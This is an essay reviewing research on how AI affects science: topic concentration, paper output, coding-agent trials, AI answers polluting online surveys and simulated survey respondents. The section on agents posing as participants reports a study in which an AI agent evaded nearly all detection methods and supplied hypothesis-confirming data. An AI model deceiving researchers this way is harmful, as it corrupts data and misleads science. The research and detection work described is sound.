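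This finding mainly concerns conventional machine learning, which finds patterns in large datasets and was the main kind of AI for most of the study's 45 years. The gap persisted when the researchers repeated the analysis on 4.8 million papers published from 2023 onwards. But even in 2025, convolutional neural networks and support vector machines, a standard classification method from the 1990s, were more common in these papers than language models. The classifier looks for mentions of AI as a research method, so a scientist who asks a chatbot for ideas and has a coding agent run the analysis could easily be counted as not using AI.

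That kind of use is now common. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists exploring new directions often asked it to propose what to investigate, while those who already had a question usually asked for help refining or evaluating it. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google and its collaborators, found that scientists use specialised models to make predictions and classify data, and language models for general analysis, coding and manuscripts. The two kinds of model could affect research topics differently. Specialised models need large datasets, which limits where scientists can use them, whereas chatbots can discuss any topic but may give thousands of scientists similar suggestions.

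### What later studies found

Later studies use other measures and reach conflicting results. Castro-Torres and colleagues support the finding of concentration. They analysed 227 million works published up to 2024 in all fields, including the social sciences, and used a language model to separate works that applied AI from those that only discussed it. The works that applied AI clustered in fewer topics. They also attracted more citations and, in most fields, more retractions.

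By contrast, *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that almost 22 per cent of AI papers ranked in the top tenth for novel combinations of existing ideas, against under 10 per cent of other papers. Both findings can be true. Applying a neural network to an old medical question is an unusual combination the first time. If thousands of teams do something similar, each paper may look novel even though together they cover a narrow range of topics. However, AI papers were slightly less likely than others to introduce a new phrase, a rough sign of a new concept.

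Neither study tested whether whole fields have narrowed over time, as the monoculture argument predicts. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, using the full texts of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. They recorded how often each paper used each scientific term and compared 100,000 random pairs of papers a year, scoring each pair from 0 (identical terms) to 1 (none in common). The average score stayed flat in mathematics and physics. In computer science it fell almost in a straight line, but the fall began long before ChatGPT and slowed slightly after 2021.

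Most of the apparent decline in the range of topics in the health and life sciences disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 phrases found in standard statements about licences, data sharing and author contributions. Before they did so, papers seemed to have become more alike, as critics feared, and the change had sped up after 2022. The researchers chose the phrases after seeing the decline and checking which terms the papers shared. That calls for some caution, but a licence statement is plainly not a research topic. The same problem could affect any measure that uses full texts. Hao and colleagues avoided it by using only titles and abstracts.

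Another study found more variety. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, tracked 775,323 scientists, most of them in biomedical fields. The average scientist published in 2.3 fields in 2022 and 2.8 in 2025, 16 per cent more than the earlier trend predicted. The share who published in a field new to them rose from 30 to 36 per cent. Papers also became more evenly distributed over some 3,000 topics, so scientists were not all moving to the same few topics.

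Zheng and colleagues do not attribute the change to AI. Authors whose writing showed the strongest signs of AI had already worked in more fields than other authors before 2023, and the gap widened afterwards. AI may have helped them work in even more fields, or it may simply have appealed to people who already worked in many.

These results count against the idea that language models had narrowed science by 2025. They are weaker evidence about coding agents, because many papers published in 2025 report work that began a year or more earlier. Most evidence on newer tools comes from asking them for ideas. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), ideas from AI agents covered a 7.5 per cent narrower range than human papers in the same research areas, and ideas from different models often fell in the same parts of an area. Such ideas narrow science only if scientists adopt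 them without adding their own.

### When concentration helps

In January, Marginal Revolution's *Claims about AI and science* (2026) quoted Hao and colleagues' figures and added that the contraction "does not have to be a negative". Hao and colleagues partly agree, writing that overlapping attention may help scientists replicate and extend results and may produce solid answers to central questions sooner. But they worry that science will settle on explanations that are better than similar ones but not the best overall, as the simulated research teams did when they copied an early leader.

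Across 252 sub-fields, Hao and colleagues found almost no correlation between a sub-field's range of topics and either its average citations or its disruption scores. They take this to mean that variety does no harm and so is worth keeping, but the result also gives no sign that variety does any good, at least by these measures. Citations are a poor test because they favor popular topics, and the benefit of a neglected approach may take decades to appear, as it did with continental drift. Hao and colleagues do report that AI papers have lower disruption scores, which suggests that these papers mostly develop existing lines of work.

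As with Kitcher's chemists, the best division of effort depends on the problem, so a 4.63 per cent narrower range could help one field and harm another. Computer science deserves the closest attention. Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026) describes an October preprint by Beichen Lu and four co-authors, including James Evans, who also co-wrote the *Nature* paper. The preprint suggests that major AI breakthroughs draw so much attention to the winning approach that fewer alternatives remain for the next breakthrough. AI has nevertheless advanced very rapidly while research has concentrated in this way.

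Requarth instead blames academia's reward system, which he thinks was already broken and is now being sped up by AI. Universities judge researchers by papers, grants and citations, so sensible researchers choose safe projects that reliably yield papers, and AI lets them do more of these. The matched comparison partly supports this, since AI users did gain citations and papers. If he is right, scientists would still crowd into safe topics without AI, only more slowly.

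Teams crowded onto one problem can help knowledge accumulate by testing each other's results and abandoning what fails, but only if they read each other's work and publish their failures. That makes the engagement finding more worrying than the narrower range of topics, even if part of that finding has a harmless explanation. Another paper that Evans co-wrote, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026), reports that no language model it tested spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, the idea that an effect does not exist, although newer reasoning models explored a wider range of ideas than older ones. In 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025, claims of no effect became much rarer after the release of ChatGPT. The timing does not prove that ChatGPT was responsible, but a crowded field especially needs such claims so that other teams know what to stop trying.

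## Language models and the number of papers scientists write

In the study of 40 million papers, scientists who used AI published more than comparable colleagues. That helps their careers, but more papers need not mean more knowledge. The number of scientific papers has grown exponentially for more than a century, while progress, as far as anyone can measure it, has stayed level or slowed. Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *Could AI slow science?*, call this the *production-progress paradox* and expect AI to widen the gap.

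### More papers, but not more breakthroughs

Scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900. Nobody can count progress so easily, so Kapoor and Narayanan rely on indirect measures from other researchers:

- Papers with high disruption scores make up a shrinking share of the total. Their number has stayed roughly constant.
- The number of distinct phrases in paper titles, a rough sign of new ideas, grew until the early 2000s and then stopped growing.
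- Scientists who compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, although far more people and money went into later research.
- In 1970, 90 per cent of the papers behind that year's Nobel prizes were less than 20 years old. By 2015 the figure was 50 per cent.
- Semiconductors, farming and medicine need ever more researchers to keep improving at the same rate.

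Each measure has flaws, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. Changes in citation habits could explain the fall in disruptive papers, and AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures, does not count as disruptive under this measure. Nobel committees may take longer to recognize discoveries than they used to. Together, the measures are fairly clear evidence that science makes less progress per paper and per researcher, but weaker evidence on whether total progress has slowed. If the number of breakthroughs each year stays constant while the number of papers doubles every 12 years, the share of papers that are breakthroughs halves over the same period, even if the extra papers do no harm.

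Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that science is slowing partly because it produces too many papers. Other people think it is slowing because the easy discoveries are gone, in which case AI might help with the hard ones. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that new tools keep opening new fields, such as molecular biology and computer science, with easy discoveries of their own.

### How extra papers could slow science

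The main mechanism they propose is limited attention. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who found that when a field publishes very many papers, citations go to work that is already famous and it is harder for new ideas to become widely known. This gives researchers a reason to stay close to familiar work.

An increase in the number of papers can help or harm a field, depending on how well researchers can pick out the valuable ones. Suppose the researchers in a field can read 100 papers closely each year, and that 20 of the 100 papers written are valuable. They read all 20. Then AI doubles the output to 200 papers, of which 30 are valuable. Researchers will find all 30 if they can tell in advance which papers are good, but only about 15 if they can't.

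Kapoor and Narayanan have better evidence about errors. They have collected flaws in more than 600 papers that used machine learning, across 30 fields. Their *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), a submission to two US senators, gives the example of researchers training a model on the data they later use to test it. If the training and test sets contain different X-rays of the same patients, a model can score well by recognising the patients and then fail on new patients. Another team examined more than 400 papers that used AI to diagnose COVID-19 and found no clinically useful tool among them. In many of the fields that Kapoor and Narayanan covered, most of the papers examined had errors. That doesn't give the error rate for all research that uses AI, since people probably look hardest where they already suspect a problem.

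Reviewers rarely catch such mistakes because they don't usually read code, and often can't. Of 1,800 biomedical papers whose authors promised to share their data and code, 93 per cent did not share them. A 2016 study found errors in a fifth of genetics papers, partly because Excel had turned gene names such as Septin 2 into dates. Coding agents may remove some such mistakes, since they often write better code than the scientists who use them. But running a method takes much less skill than noticing that it has gone wrong, and agents make running one even easier.

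Another worry is that good predictions could keep scientists from abandoning bad theories. For centuries astronomers predicted the planets' positions well with a model that put the Earth at the centre. Whenever a prediction missed, they added a small extra circle to a planet's path. The Sun-centred model won because it was far simpler, not because it was more accurate. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that AI will let scientists in every field improve their predictions in a similar way, without correcting their theories. In one experiment they cite, a model trained on 10 million orbits predicted planets' paths very well without having learned the law of gravity. The experiment shows that a model can predict without explaining, but it doesn't show that scientists stop looking for explanations once they have good predictions. The worry also applies more to specialised predictive models than to a chatbot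 that helps to write a paper.

The last mechanism Kapoor and Narayanan describe is that AI could empty fields by solving problems without helping people understand the answers. The mathematician William Thurston recalled something similar happening without computers. By his account, he proved so many of the main theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, that colleagues advised students to avoid it. He thought plenty of interesting questions remained, but his papers were hard to follow, and mathematicians earn credit by proving theorems, so few people had a reason to master what he had done. This is one man's recollection, but it describes a field that lost people because someone produced results too fast.

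A reader of the essay's repost on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that it discusses models like those of July 2025, while the AI leaders it responds to were predicting far more capable ones. This weakens the essay's argument about errors, since better models may make fewer of them, but not its argument about attention, since better models will produce more papers for the same number of readers.

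### Speeding up the wrong part

Kapoor and Narayanan compare efforts to speed up research with AI to widening a motorway when the hold-up is a toll booth. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, makes a related point using Amdahl's law, a rule from engineering. If a tool makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

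If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5 per cent of a biomedical project, doing them 100 times faster speeds up the project by only about 5 per cent. The rest of the time goes on grant applications, ethics approval, breeding mice and waiting for reviewers. A social scientist who analyses existing data has more to gain. If analysis takes 30 per cent of a project and an agent does it ten times faster, the project goes about 37 per cent faster.

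Amdahl's law still predicts a small gain, though, so AI can make things worse only if the extra work clogs the slow stage. Something like this has happened in software companies. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI agents made programmers more productive, but only part of the gain reached the firms' output because reviews of new code took longer and more of the code needed revision. A company can reorganise when its reviewers fall behind, but a scientific field has no one in charge who could do this. *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), a commentary in *Science*, describes publishing as slower and more expensive because people must check AI-generated papers so carefully.

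### The brickyard

Bernard Forscher, of the Mayo Clinic, made a similar complaint long before language models existed. *Chaos in the Brickyard* (Forscher, 1963), a fable that *Science* printed as a letter, describes scientists as builders who assemble bricks (facts) into edifices (explanations or laws). At first the builders made their own bricks to fit a plan (a theory). Then brickmaking became a separate trade, and the brickmakers forgot what the bricks were for. Money, recruits and "ingenious automatic machinery" raised production, and most makers chose shapes that were easy to make. Journals became storage yards. Builders could no longer find the right brick or a clear piece of ground to build on, and sometimes nobody bothered to distinguish a pile of bricks from a building.

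Forscher insists that the bricks were excellent, so his complaint would stand even if AI systems never made mistakes. But the letter also gives us reason to be cautious about such warnings. Scientists published far fewer papers in 1963 than they do now, and by the end of that decade geologists had put together plate tectonics, which is Kapoor and Narayanan's own example of real progress. Perhaps surplus bricks do less harm than Forscher feared, or perhaps scientists would have built much more without them, but nobody can test which is true.

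Munger quotes the letter to argue against Andy Hall's call for a hundredfold increase in research, and calls the policy of making as many papers as possible "brickmaxxing". He also quotes the computational social scientist Duncan Watts, who said in 2019 that he had spent 20 years throwing papers over a wall for others to apply, only to find no one on the other side. In political science, the number of papers per author was already rising before language models. Palmer, in *The Human Element in Social Science Research*, cites figures showing that from 2003 to 2023 the number of authors in the field tripled while the number of papers rose more than fivefold, an increase of at least two-thirds in papers per author. Nearly all of that increase came before language models could have had much effect.

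Munger wants academics to spend the time that AI saves on reading, combining the results of studies, and checking the analyses that curious amateurs can now produce with AI. He mentions an author who made several beginners' mistakes in survey research while estimating how many people used GLP-1 weight-loss drugs. The author noticed because the answer was preposterous, but a less extreme error would have been harder to spot. The plan is sensible, but reading doesn't improve a scholar's chances of tenure, so academics may well use the saved time to write more papers, as Munger partly concedes.

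### Writing with a language model

Early evidence suggests that language models increase the number of papers scientists write. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

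Kusumegi and colleagues had to infer from word choice who had used a language model. They measured how often each word appeared in abstracts from before 2023, then had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite those abstracts and measured again. In a simplified, invented example, one word appears in 2 per cent of the human abstracts and 10 per cent of the rewritten ones, and another in 1 per cent and 4 per cent. If the words occur independently, an abstract containing both is 20 times as common among the rewritten ones (5 × 4). The researchers counted an author as a user from the month when one of the author's preprints first scored above a threshold. They then compared each user's output before and after that month with the output of similar authors who showed no sign of using a language model. They left out core AI research, which was growing quickly anyway.

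The table gives the estimated increase in the number of preprints per author.

| Server | All users | Users with Asian names at institutions in Asia |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 36.2% | 43.0% |
| bioRxiv | 52.9% | 89.3% |
| SSRN | 59.8% | 88.9% |

For users with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, the increase ranged from 23.7 per cent on arXiv to 46.2 per cent on SSRN. The researchers used names and institutions as a rough guide to who had grown up speaking English. The pattern makes sense if language models helped mainly by making papers easier to write, and it is the most encouraging part of the study. A biologist in Seoul who used to spend weeks on the English of each paper may have had good results that went unpublished.

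The size of the gains is less certain because, as in the study of 40 million papers, people who post more papers have more chances to be counted as users. Some authors would therefore appear to start using a language model during a productive period that had other causes. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and do not claim to have shown that language models caused the gains, although their result held when they changed the detection method and the threshold.

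### Polished prose as a sign of quality

If readers are to find the good papers among many, they need signs of quality, and well-written prose used to be one. Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether it still is. They measured the complexity of each abstract by reversing the Flesch Reading Ease score, a standard formula:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

An abstract with 20 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores about 34. One with 25 words per sentence and 2 syllables per word scores about 12, and a lower score means more complex writing. The measure of quality was whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

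More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in papers without signs of AI, as earlier research had found, but with a lower chance in papers with signs of AI. The researchers found the same reversal when they counted promotional words, and again in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference. They conclude that complex AI-written language often disguises weak research.

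Another explanation is that reviewers had learned to recognise AI prose and disliked it. The most ornate abstracts would then do worst even if the research was sound, and neither publication nor reviewers' scores can distinguish the two explanations. The reversed score also rises with longer words and sentences, which is an odd way to define good writing. But editors lose a useful shortcut for judging papers under either explanation. Kusumegi and colleagues expect some editors to rely instead on authors' reputations and universities, as Gunitsky also fears. That would hurt the newcomers who had benefited from easier writing.

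### What users read and cite

The study's findings on reading go against Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect AI to send even more attention to famous papers. In February 2023 Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its Bing search engine. Kusumegi and colleagues used records of 246 million arXiv views and downloads, including the site each reader came from, to compare visitors from Bing and Google before and after the change. After it, Bing's visitors opened books at a 26.3 per cent higher rate, and they opened papers that were slightly newer and less cited.

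Authors were 11.9 per cent more likely to cite books after they started using language models, though there was no detectable increase on SSRN. The works they cited were about four and a half months newer on average and had about 2 per cent fewer citations. These changes are small, but critics had predicted the opposite. The data cannot show whether a whole field now cites a wider range of work, because thousands of authors could be adding the same newer papers. Mathijs de Vaan, one of the researchers, says in CEP's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) that the team counted only references it could confirm as real and is studying invented ones separately.

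All these data stop in June 2024, before AI systems could carry out an analysis from start to finish. They show what happened when writing became easier, but coding agents reduce the effort needed for much more than writing.

### A survey of 1,260 social scientists

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists from February and March 2026. Of the respondents, 81 per cent had used AI in their research, but only 20 per cent used a coding agent more than once a week. That share was 39 per cent among economists, 25 per cent among political scientists and 4 per cent in education research. Doctoral students and postdocs used agents more than twice as often as tenured professors, and people with typically male names used them more than twice as often as people with typically female names. Researchers at top universities were 40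 per cent more likely to use them than researchers elsewhere.

Agent users reported posting about 75 per cent more working papers over the previous six months than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage, a difference of about half a paper per person. They also started about 10 per cent more projects and sent out more grant proposals, but they did not submit more papers to journals. This may be because getting a paper ready for a journal takes time and agents had only recently become popular, but the report's authors also suggest that agents help more with starting a project than with perfecting the final paper.

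Respondents rated on a ten-point scale how AI would affect researchers' output of publishable papers and the social sciences as a whole. Half gave 8 or more for output, and 70 per cent were more optimistic about output than about the social sciences. This fits the production-progress paradox, but the 70 per cent would include someone who gave 9 for output and 7 for the social sciences, and who therefore expects AI to benefit both.

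The respondents were not typical social scientists. They had volunteered for a study that offered some of them free Claude accounts, and Lyttelton and Wilmers's recruitment notice required an empirical paper from the previous six months, which excluded anyone in a slow period. Anthropic also sells the most popular agent, which 86 per cent of the agent users reported using. This commercial interest does not seem to have produced flattering results, since the report includes the caveat that early adopters may simply have been more productive people.

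### What the randomised trial adds

The survey was the starting point for Anthropic's Claude Code trial. In the full results, Anthropic reports that 20 per cent of the social scientists it surveyed regularly used coding agents in March, rising to 40 per cent in October. The trial compared the 400 researchers who received Claude Code with a control group of 560. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code*, reports that the team also followed 248 people who already used agents. The table shows both comparisons.

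| | Existing agent users, compared with non-users | Researchers given Claude Code, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical projects started | 24% more | 14% more |
| Papers | 27% more posted | 3.5% more submitted or posted (interval: −6.4% to +14.5%) |
| Quality, as scored by an AI grader | 0.28 standard deviations higher | no clear difference |

Existing users look far more productive, but most of their lead in papers disappears when the tool is assigned at random. Some of the difference may be real, because existing users had more practice with agents and had chosen them to suit their work. But the gap is a good reason to distrust any comparison between people who adopted AI and people who did not, including those in the May survey and, to a lesser extent, Kusumegi's study. Most of the trial's participants probably had chatbots already, so it measures what a coding agent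 adds to a chatbot, which is narrower than what Kusumegi's study measures.

### Could the gains come later?

Supporters of AI can reasonably answer that six months is too short for most new projects to become papers. If the extra projects turned into papers at the usual rate, output would eventually rise by about 14 per cent, which is just inside the interval the trial measured. The trial may also understate what agents can do. Free access lasted only two months. After that, 31 per cent of the group given free access paid for it, as did 14 per cent of the control group.

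Economists have seen such a delay before. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains appeared in the late 1990s. Blekhman accepts the parallel but points out that the gains came only after companies reorganised their work and retrained their staff. He describes Capable, a start-up that says it can get from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. It managed this largely by building its own animal facility, getting protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. For universities and funders, the equivalent would be faster grants, ethics approval and peer review.

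AI companies' own estimates of future gains are much larger than the trial's result. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), it estimates a roughly twofold gain in computational fields with current technology and up to sixteenfold in future scenarios, with laboratory work limiting the gains in biology and chemistry. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, 98 per cent of scientists expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, although all the respondents were on an OpenAI plan for academics. Their most common reason was that they would finish research tasks faster, which is the kind of gain that Kapoor and Narayanan think science doesn't need.

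The reply about delay is persuasive for papers but weaker for knowledge. More finished papers would also need people to read, check and use them, and none of the evidence shows AI increasing the time scientists spend on that. The trial's quality scores can't settle the matter, because the grader, Claude Opus 5.5, can't know from a manuscript whether its findings will last. Following the 14 per cent of extra projects for several more years would be more informative, especially if the researchers recorded how many led to results that other people replicated or built on.

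## AI answers in survey research

The extra papers that AI helps researchers produce are reliable only if their data are. Much of social science relies on people's answers to questions, now collected mostly online, and language models have begun to supply some of those answers. Some participants submit AI text as their own, and others send an AI agent to take a survey for the payment. Researchers also deliberately use *simulated respondents*, language models that answer survey questions in place of people.

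### The 45 per cent estimate

Raluca Rilla, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, once received the survey answer "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do." She and her colleagues estimate that people copy and paste up to 45 per cent of the responses to such surveys from language models, according to Nature's *Will AI ruin the social sciences — or revolutionize them?* (2026).

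*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45 per cent of participants in one pilot study tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. The study had no safeguards and ran on Prolific, a platform where people take surveys for pay. Many of the answers read like AI text, but the 45 per cent counts copying and pasting, not AI answers. It would include someone who copied the question into a translation tool and miss someone who retyped a chatbot's answer from a phone. It is also the highest rate the team saw, and it comes from a single page.

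The team's wording has become more careful. An earlier version of the article, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025), described "evidently LLM-mediated responses" in up to 45 per cent of submissions. It also describes the main study, in which the researchers blocked pasting and added bot checks. Only 4.7 per cent of participants tried to copy or paste, but a few participants who passed every check gave identical nonsensical answers.

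Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, found that up to 24 per cent of online workers used a language model even when the researchers had asked them not to. Some only want help with their English, but even that can spoil the data. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* compares AI answers with human ones from three studies that predate ChatGPT. The AI answers were more uniform and more positive, particularly about social groups. If a participant has a chatbot polish a hostile remark, the answer may no longer show the prejudice that the researcher wanted to measure.

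### Agents that pose as participants

In 2025 the Dartmouth political scientist Sean Westwood reported in the journal *PNAS* that an AI agent could complete online surveys with coherent answers and evade nearly all existing detection methods. It could also guess a researcher's hypothesis and supply data that confirmed it. According to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), between 10 and 52 fake responses would have been enough to reverse the predicted winner in seven major national polls before the 2024 election. That number is small partly because the race was close. In a poll of 1,500 people, a one-point lead is only 15 supporters, so 16 fake answers for the trailing candidate would reverse the order, but such a poll could not reliably identify the leader anyway. The agent's ability to confirm hypotheses is a more serious threat to science, because a false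 result would look like a successful experiment.

Westwood showed what an AI agent can do but did not measure how many agents are taking surveys. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out that completing a survey from a link is much easier than maintaining a credible account on a platform that monitors its members. One coauthor works for Prolific, and another used to advise it.

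In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried twelve AI-detection tests on several AI agents and on 211 people surveyed in person. They kept the five tests that best separated the two groups. Of the people surveyed in person, 2.4 per cent failed at least one of the five. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6 per cent on Prolific, not significantly higher than in person, to 41 per cent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

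The survey asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. MTurk respondents gave an average rating of 2.33, against 0.86 for people surveyed in person. When Zhang and colleagues removed everyone who had failed a test, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, and the difference was no longer significant. A researcher who had skipped the tests would have concluded, based partly on AI answers, that the public is fairly relaxed about AI in surveys.

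*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, found far fewer agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Between 11 and 16 per cent of MTurk responses seemed to come from agents, but no other platform exceeded 1 per cent, and the suspicious responses looked more like those of scripted bots than of language models. Prolific paid for the study and built its detection tool. Westwood turned down an invitation to take part. He told Retraction Watch, in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, that outside researchers cannot verify the results because they have no access to the tool.

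The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Zhang's tests also catch real people who look up or paste answers, so a platform with a 6 per cent failure rate could have hardly any agents. Both studies found MTurk by far the worst platform, and it stopped accepting new customers in July 2026. Agents were probably rare on well-run platforms at the time of the studies, but that could change quickly. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) warn that free models are weakening the cost barrier that has kept agents out.

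Surveys that anyone can join through a public link are more exposed to AI-generated answers. A podiatry team expected about 60 responses to a survey it launched in September 2025. According to *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research*, 32 arrived in the first three weeks, and the total jumped to 2,334 in the fourth. The team suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

People also cheat without AI. Leib Litman, a co-founder of the survey company CloudResearch, investigated MTurk accounts with a history of poor answers that others had blamed on bots. When he showed the account holders pictures of objects such as an aubergine, 96 per cent used the Indian English name ("brinjal") instead of the American one, and video interviews confirmed that they were people. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not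 Bots*, Litman argues that such respondents are still a greater danger than bots. Westwood agrees that the most common kind of fraud is probably still people rushing through surveys for money.

### What it costs to keep surveys human

The simplest remedies are to ask participants not to use AI and to block pasting. These reduce AI use somewhat, but Rilla and colleagues warn that mentioning AI too much can make participants suspect that the other people in a study are bots and behave differently.

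Platforms can also verify their members. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, writes that his company checks identity documents, runs more than 50 screening checks and pays researchers back twice the cost of any response that turns out to come from an agent. Gordon's study found that platforms that recruit their own members charge more per response but cost less per usable response. If one platform charges $2 a response and 90 per cent are usable, each usable response costs $2.22, while at $1.50 and 50 per cent it costs $3. Zhang and colleagues want independent researchers to keep auditing the platforms and to vary the tests, since an agent is much harder to catch when its designer knows the tests. They expect online research to become more expensive.

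Westwood suggests returning to face-to-face interviews, student samples and recruitment by postal address. The American National Election Studies and the General Social Survey, two long-running American surveys, interview people face to face. According to *Public opinion trends in American society*, this makes AI respondents virtually impossible. But face-to-face interviews require many more staff, and student samples leave out most of the population. Gordon calls a return to only in-person work "extremely regressive" because in-person samples are usually less diverse than online ones. A reasonable compromise would be to keep using verified online panels and replicate the most important findings in person.

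### How researchers simulate respondents

To simulate a survey respondent, a researcher gives a language model a survey question and a profile, such as "You are a 45-year-old woman. You are married, have two children and work as a nurse." The model answers in that role, and the researcher repeats this with many profiles. This costs much less than surveying people. The Conway Daily Sun reports that one provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, paid between half a cent and one cent for each simulated respondent, or $5 to $10 per 1,000.

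Lisa Argyle, Ethan Busby and four colleagues popularized the method with *Out of One, Many* (2022). They gave profiles of real Americans to GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, and compared its answers with those people's answers. The model reproduced many group patterns, such as which kinds of people voted for which candidate. In the most demanding test, the researchers gave the model a person's answers to eleven questions and asked it for the twelfth. But as *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) points out, they compared overall patterns and did not check whether the model answered correctly for each individual.

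Later researchers tried to imitate individuals by giving the model much more information. One team interviewed more than 1,000 people for two hours each and reported 85 per cent accuracy on the General Social Survey. That figure is the rate at which the model matched people's answers divided by the rate at which people repeated their own. For example, if people give the same answer twice 80 per cent of the time and the model matches them 68 per cent of the time, the result is 68 / 80, or 85 per cent.

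In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used a language model to build "digital twins" of real people from their answers to more than 500 questions. They then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes and scored how closely the answers matched, with 1 meaning an exact match. The twins scored 0.748. The same model scored 0.746 when given only 14 demographic facts about each person and 0.734 when given no information about them, while random guesses scored 0.629. The extra detail did help the model predict how people ranked relative to one another, but the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was still only about 0.20.

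The twins' average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error of a survey of ten people. Simulating thousands more respondents would not reduce this error, because it comes from the model, not the sample size.

### How an average can hide disagreement

Lam and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to create 30 simulated copies of each of the 2,012 Singaporeans who took part in the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. Respondents rate how justifiable various acts are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The table shows four of the results.

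| | Human average | Simulated average | Human standard deviation | Simulated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 4.06 | 4.10 | 3.17 | 1.05 |
| Death penalty | 4.70 | 5.33 | 2.99 | 0.69 |
| Homosexuality | 3.38 | 4.20 | 2.99 | 1.96 |
| Benefits fraud | 2.51 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 0.00 |

Real and simulated Singaporeans give nearly the same average answer on euthanasia, but the real answers vary much more. Suppose ten people answer 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 5, 5, 6, 8 and 9, and ten others answer 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. Both groups average 4, but the standard deviation is 2.9 in the first and 1.1 in the second, much like those of the real and simulated Singaporeans. Four people in the first group think euthanasia is never justifiable and two largely accept it, while nobody in the second group holds either view.

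Across all 27 questions, the simulated answers had less than a quarter of the spread of the human answers. Some of the human spread is error from people mishearing questions or answering carelessly, which a good simulation need not reproduce. But leaving out such error cannot explain the result for benefits fraud, where practically every simulated respondent chose 1. The spread was most realistic on homosexuality, which Lam and colleagues think the model treats as the only moral issue Singaporeans actively dispute. The simulated averages were also sometimes wrong. On a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 is total agreement, Singaporeans averaged 1.24 on the statement that immigrants fill important jobs, while simulated respondents averaged 2.00.

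Digital twins built from rich personal data were meant to fix this loss of variety, but Peng's twins varied less than the people they copied on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and stronger models did not clearly do better. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* also found that extra data and a better model sometimes made simulated polls worse, though Verasight sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in that finding.

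### Whole people and minority groups

A simulation can match the real distribution of answers to every question and still get the combinations of answers wrong. Suppose half a population supports both gun control and abortion rights and the other half opposes both. A simulation that generates each respondent's two answers independently would show the correct 50 per cent support on each question, but a quarter of its respondents would support only gun control and another quarter only abortion rights, combinations that nobody in the real population holds. Social scientists mostly study how answers are related, so this error can matter more than a wrong average.

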